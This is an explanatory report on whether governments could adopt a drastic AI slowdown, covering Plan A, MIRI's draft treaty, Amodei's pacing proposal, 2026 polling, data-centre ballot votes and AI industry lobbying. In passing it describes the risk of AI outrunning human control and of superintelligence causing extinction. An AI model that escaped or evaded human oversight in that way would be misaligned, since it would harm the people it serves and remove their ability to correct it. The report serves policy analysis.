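# The Political Feasibility of a Drastic AI Slowdown

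## What a drastic AI slowdown would require of governments

A drastic AI slowdown is a set of binding limits that would delay more powerful artificial intelligence by years. The limits would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so they would mainly affect a handful of companies in the United States and China. People who propose such limits are mostly concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Whether governments could find the political will for a slowdown is a separate dispute from whether one is desirable. Political will here means that those who hold power are ready to adopt a measure, accept its drawbacks and keep it in force.

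The case for slowing down starts with how developers make AI systems. An automated training process sets billions of internal numbers, and no one can yet read those numbers well enough to know how the system will act in situations unlike its training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are therefore not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that failure could mean human extinction. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies share part of this worry. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and outrun human control, while competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Opponents object mainly that a slowdown would give up very large benefits, and perhaps the lead over a hostile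 state, to avert a danger they think is remote or manageable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but grants in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who does not expect it should oppose plans of this kind.

A pause stops all gains in frontier capability, for a fixed or open-ended period. Pacing, a term AI company leaders took up in 2026, means milder, managed limits on speed. A slowdown is drastic if it causes a long delay, whatever the method. A six-week pause is therefore not drastic, but a ceiling on capability that rises a little each year for a decade is, even though development never fully stops.

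### Three proposals

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. The group estimates that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

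The deal depends on controlling chips, because training and running frontier AI takes enormous computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the steps. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. The plan estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek could still train and sell models, but only inside those data centres and only up to a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same rate. Frontier training centres would also have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the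 ending*, though data centres that serve customers would stay private.

In the scenario, governments stop raising the limit on AI capability in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and hold it there for about five years. During that time, vast numbers of these expert-level systems work inside guarded data centres on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals reliably match what people intend. Development restarts in 2040. Governments first hand certain safeguards, including control of nuclear weapons, to AIs they have come to trust, and AI then advances to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten treats the speed of this final advance as a storytelling convenience, and would delay the advance until 2100 if the trusted AIs needed that long.

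Plan A could have been slower, but three things limit how long a deal can be relied on. International deals tend to fall apart. Plan A estimates that a cheating government could use the 1.5% of chips it might hide to produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will also eventually let small, easily hidden computers do what now takes a giant data centre. A deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, which is still a long time for a government to keep an expensive promise.

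The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes an earlier halt with a lower limit on training. Under its draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the halt would have no set end date and would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that go into training a model), and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing AI could stay in use. Companies had already exceeded the proposed ceiling by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about four times as many operations as the ceiling would allow.

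Two further demands would apply well beyond the large AI companies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. And since better algorithms can raise capability without extra compute, the coalition would restrict some AI research itself, using interviews and whistleblowers to help expose violations. Against countries that held out, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a project directly. The measures are this broad because a narrower halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain around six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up, and that a US–China halt without global enforcement would gain a couple of years.

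MIRI does not expect governments to do all this at once, and it describes stages that build up to the full agreement. An earlier MIRI report, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), urged the US national security community to build the capability to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. A government could do both before deciding on a halt.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants much less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The essay, from the end of November 2026, outlines an American law instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main terms. Companies would assess the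 risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would run mandatory tests, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The law would set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval.

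Amodei's proposal would slow AI progress through a waiting period. A company with a significantly stronger model could not use it to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to keep AI from designing its own successors in a loop too fast for people to follow. Lifland's modelling suggests that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months. These estimates are highly uncertain, and Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, has a rival proposal to defend. Still, Amodei does not claim that the delay would be long. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that "Progress will still seem fast".

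The plan amounts to pacing, which falls well short of a drastic slowdown. The power to block training is harder to classify, because an agency that used it often, or that extended the waiting period from months to years, could cause a drastic slowdown under the same statute without a new vote in Congress.

### Who pays, and when

| | Plan A | MIRI draft agreement | Amodei's pacing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
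| **AI companies and investors** | Lose research secrets and any lead; keep selling models below the ceiling | Lose the business of building stronger models | Pay for tests and evaluators; wait before using new models in research |
| **Users** | Wait years for the strongest systems | Keep current AI; forgo better models, perhaps for decades | Notice little |
| **Armed forces** | Lose secret frontier projects; open sites to a rival's auditors | Lose secret frontier projects; accept monitoring of chips | Bear little direct cost |
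| **The leading state (the US)** | Trades its lead for an enforced tie | Gives up its lead | Spends a little of its lead |
| **Who gains most** | China, companies behind the frontier, citizens through a dividend, everyone if the danger is real | Everyone, if the danger is real | The public, if tests catch dangerous models |
| **When costs arrive** | From 2029, with the hardest restraint from 2035 to 2040 | From the start | With each new model |
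| **When gains arrive** | Growth in the early 2030s, safety around 2040 | Mostly as disasters that never happen | Within months |

Armed forces would also have to make sacrifices, because neither the United States nor China could trust a deal that excluded military data centres. A deal would be awkward for Washington because the United States would give up its lead. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has a reason to sign Plan A because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own draft, along with forgone benefits and losses in financial markets.

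Plan A tries to compensate the losers. In its scenario, AI below the ceiling still makes the economy roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan for the 80,000 Hours podcast. A "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Much of the political problem would go away if governments could count on that money, but they would have to sign in 2029, before any of it existed, based on a forecast that many economists would reject. Astral Codex Ten admits that if AI brings only a few modest innovations by the 2040s, the whole argument for the plan is wrong.

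MIRI's draft is politically harder. It imposes immediate losses on firms and investors, who know what they are losing, while voters cannot observe its main benefit, the avoidance of a catastrophe. Even very small burdens meet resistance. Anthropic adopted a waiting period in November 2026, but set it at 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lifland estimates puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

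### Adopting a limit, putting it into force, keeping it

To slow AI drastically, a government would have to pass three separate tests of political will, and it could pass one but fail another.

To adopt a limit, the people with the power to commit a country must do so over the objections of those who stand to lose. Plan A and the MIRI draft require this to happen in Washington and Beijing at about the same time. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development immediately, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. That might make a deal with China easier, but American politicians would have to accept the drawbacks of a pause before they had anything in return.

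To enforce a limit, officials have to count chips, send inspectors and refuse permission for training runs that powerful companies want. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would need one to two years of work, so either side could reconsider after signing but before the controls were ready. Enforcement is probably the most important test for Amodei's plan, because a power to block dangerous training has little effect if regulators are afraid to use it.

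To keep a limit in place, governments would have to make the same decision every year, often with different people in office. A deal running from 2029 to 2040 would have to outlast the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 and five elections to the House of Representatives. Plan A also puts its strictest phase late, when AI is already doing the work of top experts and the next advance looks most valuable. Plan A hopes that by then trustworthy AI forecasters will be advising voters and politicians and will persuade them to stay the course. Such advisers could help keep a deal in place, but they would arrive too late to help get one adopted.

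Technical work on how to enforce and verify a slowdown tends to assume that governments will want one. Scher and colleagues want an agreement ready "once the political will to do so exists", and say that it does not exist yet. Plan A stipulates a wise American government. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the plan left its political assumptions unstated, beginning with the idea that leaders will come to see AI and the rivalry with China as one problem, when most politicians treat them as two. Assuming political will is a reasonable division of labour, since engineers can design an inspection system without predicting whether Congress will support it, but proof that governments could enforce a limit is not evidence that they would.

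As of December 2026, no government has adopted a binding limit on the pace of frontier AI, and the US bills that would let regulators block dangerous models have not become law. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Catastrophic AI risk had reached the top of the agenda for the September meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), and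 the White House then took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

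## How public concern does and does not become political pressure

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, yet very few voted on that basis in November 2026. Public concern puts pressure on a government only if several conditions are met. People have to worry about AI, and the issue has to matter enough to them to compete with prices, health care and war. Pollsters call this importance salience. Voters then need a candidate or ballot measure that lets them act on their concern. Finally, the politicians who win have to interpret the result as a request for limits on frontier AI, even though they could often satisfy the same voters with easier measures.

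### What people say they want

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Its summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), reports that 64% think AI is developing too quickly; the share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

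The public already held these views at the start of the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were unsure. The September calls for a slowdown from the heads of the AI companies do not seem to have changed the share who said "too quickly" much, though the comparison is loose because the two surveys offered slightly different answer options.

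Someone who answers that AI is moving "too fast" might support almost any slowdown proposal, from Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days to MIRI's open-ended halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, comes closer to distinguishing these positions. It found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they are also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which may be why they don't want a halt.

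*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, which asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. When the choice was between binding oversight and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% preferred oversight and 21% preferred the ban. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The institute chose the pairs, and a middle option looks reasonable beside an extreme one. Still, the result agrees with the CBS poll and suggests that many people who would accept a ban would prefer something milder.

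Superintelligence draws more direct opposition. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A respondent can oppose superintelligence without having a view on chip inspections or how long a prohibition should last.

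### When the question names a cost

Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI should slow down, so some pollsters include a trade-off in the question. A Quinnipiac University poll, summarised in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), asked about independent safety standards that might slow development. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety and data-security rules, even if that slows AI progress, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

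Other pollsters named China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that contrasted a careful approach with rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) presents a poll by the firm Change Research. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a political advocacy group, asked voters the same question twice, the second time after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

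| Poll | Who answered | Cost in the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, as summarised by EconoTimes | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% support safety standards |
| Gallup | US adults | Slower development | About 80% keep the rules; 9% prefer speed; 11% unsure |
| Fox News, as reported by Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Less speed against rivals like China | 8 in 10 careful; 2 in 10 rapid |
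| Change Research, as reported by Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Possibly ceding the lead to China | A majority prefer stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | US voters | China becoming the world leader | 50% want limits; 33% want AI as quickly as possible |

Public support for AI safeguards is barely lower when they would slow progress. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% called AI guardrails important, and nearly as many backed standards that would slow development. Reminding people about China changes more minds. In the New Majority poll, the share who wanted AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after one such reminder, though half still wanted limits. A real campaign would repeat the reminder for months, but supporters of a slowdown could also answer it.

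Many voters want both AI safety and a US lead. Swartz reports that in March 2025 most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of US leadership at least 6 out of 10. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered verbal options in June, a smaller share, 43%, called US leadership extremely or very important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The importance Americans place on leading seems to depend a good deal on the response scale.

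These questions are mostly about restraint by the United States alone. Plan A and the MIRI draft would bind China too, so polls on US-only rules may understate support for a joint deal. That holds only if voters believe China would comply, and in the New Majority poll just 4% had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to do so.

Many people also doubt that the United States leads in AI. In a Pew survey, three times as many Americans named China as the more advanced country in AI as named their own, though many were unsure. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports on a global poll in which people in key US-allied countries increasingly saw China as the leader. Those allied publics would probably see an American pause as a bad deal, because the country they think is ahead could continue. They might more readily accept an agreement that also restrained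 China.

The losses described in these questions are also rather remote. Slower development or a Chinese lead would be a loss to the nation, but few people can say how it would affect them personally. A decade-long slowdown would bring losses that people can feel, such as a fall in their retirement savings or a medical treatment that arrives years later. The 80% support found in these questions may not last if people face losses like those.

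### Why the worry rarely decides a vote

In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Because respondents could name as many issues as they liked, the 35% may include people who care more about other issues.

Few voters pick AI when they have to choose the issue that matters most. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that 84% of voters in July named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or health care as their top issue. In an Associated Press election-day survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’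 top issues* (2026). After the election, Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what had driven people's votes. AI came last, at 1%, according to its founder, Brent Buchanan (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

Balara (2026) found in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. However, people can consider many problems urgent and still vote based on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

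The gap exists partly because other issues crowd out AI, and probably also because voters lack a clear choice between the parties. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters found similar distrust in the spring, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% of them thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits. Voters who care about AI but see no difference between the parties have to choose on other grounds. Some people also feel that nothing they do will matter. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing work to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

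Public disapproval of AI policy may mostly reflect disapproval of the president. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the September poll. His overall disapproval was nearly as high, at 64%, in an AP-NORC survey from about the same time.

### What the data-centre votes were about

Local ballot measures let people act on one part of the issue. On November 3, voters decided 41 contests on data centres, the buildings that house the chips on which companies train and run AI, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Ohio held 21 of the contests (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across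 10 states*). Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities approved outright bans.

The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates how united the country is, since places where a project has already caused a dispute are the most likely to hold a vote. National polls show a smaller majority on the same side. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that about six in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, would limit the number of new centres.

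The votes are still better evidence than a poll answer, because the towns gave up construction work and property tax revenue by refusing data centres. It is hard to tell how large a sacrifice this was. In Monterey Park, California, which voted for a ban in June, the developer had already withdrawn and nobody formally campaigned against the measure, as Governing reports.

The voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. Polling described in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) suggests that many people care more about the effect on community life than the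 effect on power bills. A resident could object for any of these reasons without having an opinion on how capable frontier models should become.

But views of data centres also reflected broader feelings about AI. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Told that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, some asked why more were needed when those services already worked. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that general anxiety about AI and an old distrust of technology companies affected how people saw the facilities. He also saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

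### Whether local anger can carry limits on frontier AI

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Organisers who want a slowdown have good reason to start by opposing local data centres. Their coalition would include supporters of both parties, and blocking enough sites would eventually restrict the computing power needed for frontier training. The focus-group reply about GPS and Netflix is also close to the idea behind MIRI's draft, which would let people keep existing AI but forgo stronger systems.

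However, a government can satisfy most of the complaints without restricting frontier AI. In Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026), 86% of voters support laws that would make AI data centres pay for the grid capacity they add. Such laws would weaken the complaint about bills but let training continue. Companies can also build elsewhere, since a ban in Piqua, Ohio, does not limit a model trained in Texas or abroad. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, warned against reading the votes as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

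Plan A would fit badly with this coalition because it still needs many data centres, and some people would have to live near them. Amodei's waiting period would not remove any data centres either. Opponents of data centres and supporters of frontier limits could therefore work together to stop a particular project and then disagree about the treaty.

Fear for jobs seems a more promising link, because the threat to jobs comes from what AI can do. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In the September AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Mamo heard the same fear from young union members in Michigan. But workers who fear unemployment have reason to prefer some versions of a slowdown over others. Plan A would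 still let AI become good enough to do most office jobs, and relies on its dividend to make up for lost wages. A worker who wants to keep a career would gain more from MIRI's freeze, which would hold AI at a much lower level of capability, or from a law on layoffs that left frontier research alone.

### What politicians heard

Politicians did respond to voters in 2026, mainly on data centres. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites, and that data centres made up the largest share of their AI policies. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. *How AI Backlash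 Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But few people named AI as the reason for their vote, so it may have mattered more as a symbol of rising bills and corporate influence than as an issue in its own right.

Few candidates asked for a mandate on frontier AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency for AI. He called AI the most important issue of the election, but tied it to jobs and affordability (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Super PACs on both sides of the AI debate spent more than $50 million through affiliated groups, but their advertisements largely avoided AI. The PACs evidently thought that other subjects would win more votes.

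### A majority without a leader, or without much conviction

Supporters of a slowdown can read the polls optimistically. Concern crosses party lines and neither party is closely identified with the issue, so a leader who took it up could win people from both. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which studies public opinion at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a public "waiting to see what politicians will do" and sees rewards for whichever party convinces it. On this view, AI is a low priority for voters because nobody has offered them a choice on it. The ballot measures on data centres support this argument, since people who would never have chosen a senator based on AI voted against development when they could vote on it directly.

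The pessimistic reading is that the majority is large because people have never had to give anything up for their opinion. Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026) notes that in December 2025 only 43% of Americans had heard at least something about data centres, and those are the most visible part of the industry. Opinions based on so little information can change quickly, as the China reminder suggests.

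Evidence from 2026 suggests that most of the public favours caution on AI but does not feel strongly about it. Polls by news organisations, universities and advocates find majorities for caution, even when the questions mention slower progress. That support is enough for a president to sign a deal without much fear of voters at first, but probably not enough to make a reluctant president negotiate one. A stronger test would be an election in which a candidate proposed a lasting limit on frontier AI, the opponent told voters what they would lose by it, and the issue decided a seat.

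## How AI companies shape government decisions

A majority that favours caution can lose to a much smaller group that cares more. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy would benefit everyone in a group, members gain from it whether or not they helped to win it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In a large group most people do, since no one person's effort changes the outcome. In a small group, one member may stand to gain so much that doing all the work alone is worthwhile. Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes tend to out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake, even if the large group has more to gain in total.

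A hypothetical example with plausible numbers illustrates how lopsided the incentives to campaign can be. Suppose a slowdown law would cost each of five AI companies $100 billion in lost profits and reduce risks by an amount worth $4,000 to each of 250 million American adults. The public would gain $1 trillion and the companies would lose $500 billion. Suppose a $50 million campaign for or against the law shifts its chance of passing by one percentage point. The expected gain from a campaign is then 1% of what its funder has at stake.

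| Invented figures | One AI company | One adult |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the law | $100 billion | $4,000 |
| Expected gain if someone runs a $50 million campaign | $1 billion | $40 |
| Result of paying for the whole campaign alone | $950 million ahead | Almost $50 million behind |
| Expected gain from giving $20 to the campaign | $400 | Less than a hundredth of a cent |

Any one of the companies would willingly pay for the whole campaign alone. The adults could match that spending by giving 20 cents each, and each would gain more than they gave, but none of them has a selfish reason to contribute.

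The public can still influence government decisions, though, because voting takes little effort and foundations can pay for a campaign on its behalf. The towns that rejected data centres in November fit Olson's theory rather well, because the neighbours of a proposed site are a small group with a lot at stake. The theory also predicts a united industry only if the companies want the same thing, and in 2026 their aims differed.

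### Lobbyists

Companies that lobby the US federal government must disclose their lobbying spending each quarter. *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), a tally by the political reform group Issue One, puts spending by 11 large technology companies and their trade associations at $41 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. Meta spent the most that quarter, nearly $6 million, while Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Four years earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists.

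Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog. POGO and Issue One seem to count differently. Issue One's second-quarter figures for these three companies add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than any single total. Using a broader count, Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

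None of these figures measures opposition to a slowdown, because the company totals cover every subject a firm lobbies on, which for Meta includes a good deal besides frontier AI. Some of the money also pays for lobbying in favour of rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter. Anthropic wants stricter policy on at least export controls and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, but the companies that spend the most are not asking for limits.

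It is also hard to know what the spending achieves. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current session. A lobbyist who opposes one of them usually only needs it to stall, and a bill that stalls might have done so without any lobbying. The disclosures show spending of a few million dollars a quarter, which is very little for firms that invest hundreds of billions a year. No bill for a drastic slowdown has yet come close to passing, but if one did, the companies could easily afford to multiply their lobbying budgets many times over.

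### Election money

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money. Much of it went unspent. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). A figure of $250 million that circulated after the election also includes cryptocurrency money, which White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts at about $170 million.

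Most of the AI money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to a linked organisation, Public First Action, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The Post calls Public First Action a super PAC, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as a nonprofit and says that Anthropic barred it from using the company's money on elections.

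The networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge, working from federal records, put the networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures. Even by that lower count, the race accounted for more than two-fifths of the networks' primary spending.

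Both sides could call the result a failure. Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival and lost. Leading the Future's target lost, but to another candidate who wanted AI safety rules, so the group gained little on policy. In an interview with The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarises, Bores credited the money with raising the profile of AI as a political issue. Voters also had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI for choosing between two well-known local politicians, so the race is weak evidence of whether the advertising worked.

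A super PAC can also influence legislators who never face its advertisements. The AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge fund, attacked a few opponents of the industry and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Other legislators could then see what might happen if they opposed the industry. Fairshake also spread smaller sums across safe seats, which rewarded its allies and made it look unbeatable. In 2026 it claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

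A state legislator considering an AI safety bill might well have noticed that Bores's bill attracted $8.1 million in hostile advertising. But the threat looked weaker by November. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

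The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost. These losses are weak evidence of a revolt against AI money, because 2026 was a Democratic wave. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) shows that Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent little or nothing. The wave also made the other side's spending look more effective. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost, but he might have lost without it.

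The 2026 elections therefore give legislators less reason to fear the AI industry than the 2024 elections gave them to fear the cryptocurrency industry. That could change quickly, because the AI industry's donors can give their super PACs more money at any time, and a drastic slowdown would threaten them far more than the state laws they fought in 2026.

### The argument about China

Officials who regulate frontier AI need people to explain it to them, and many of those people work for AI companies or used to. Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's senior technology appointees, was a managing director at the AI firm Scale AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that supplied much of Leading the Future's money. Such people bring useful knowledge, but also the industry's view of which problems matter. Since 2017, industry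 leaders have raised a race with China more insistently in Washington than any other problem.

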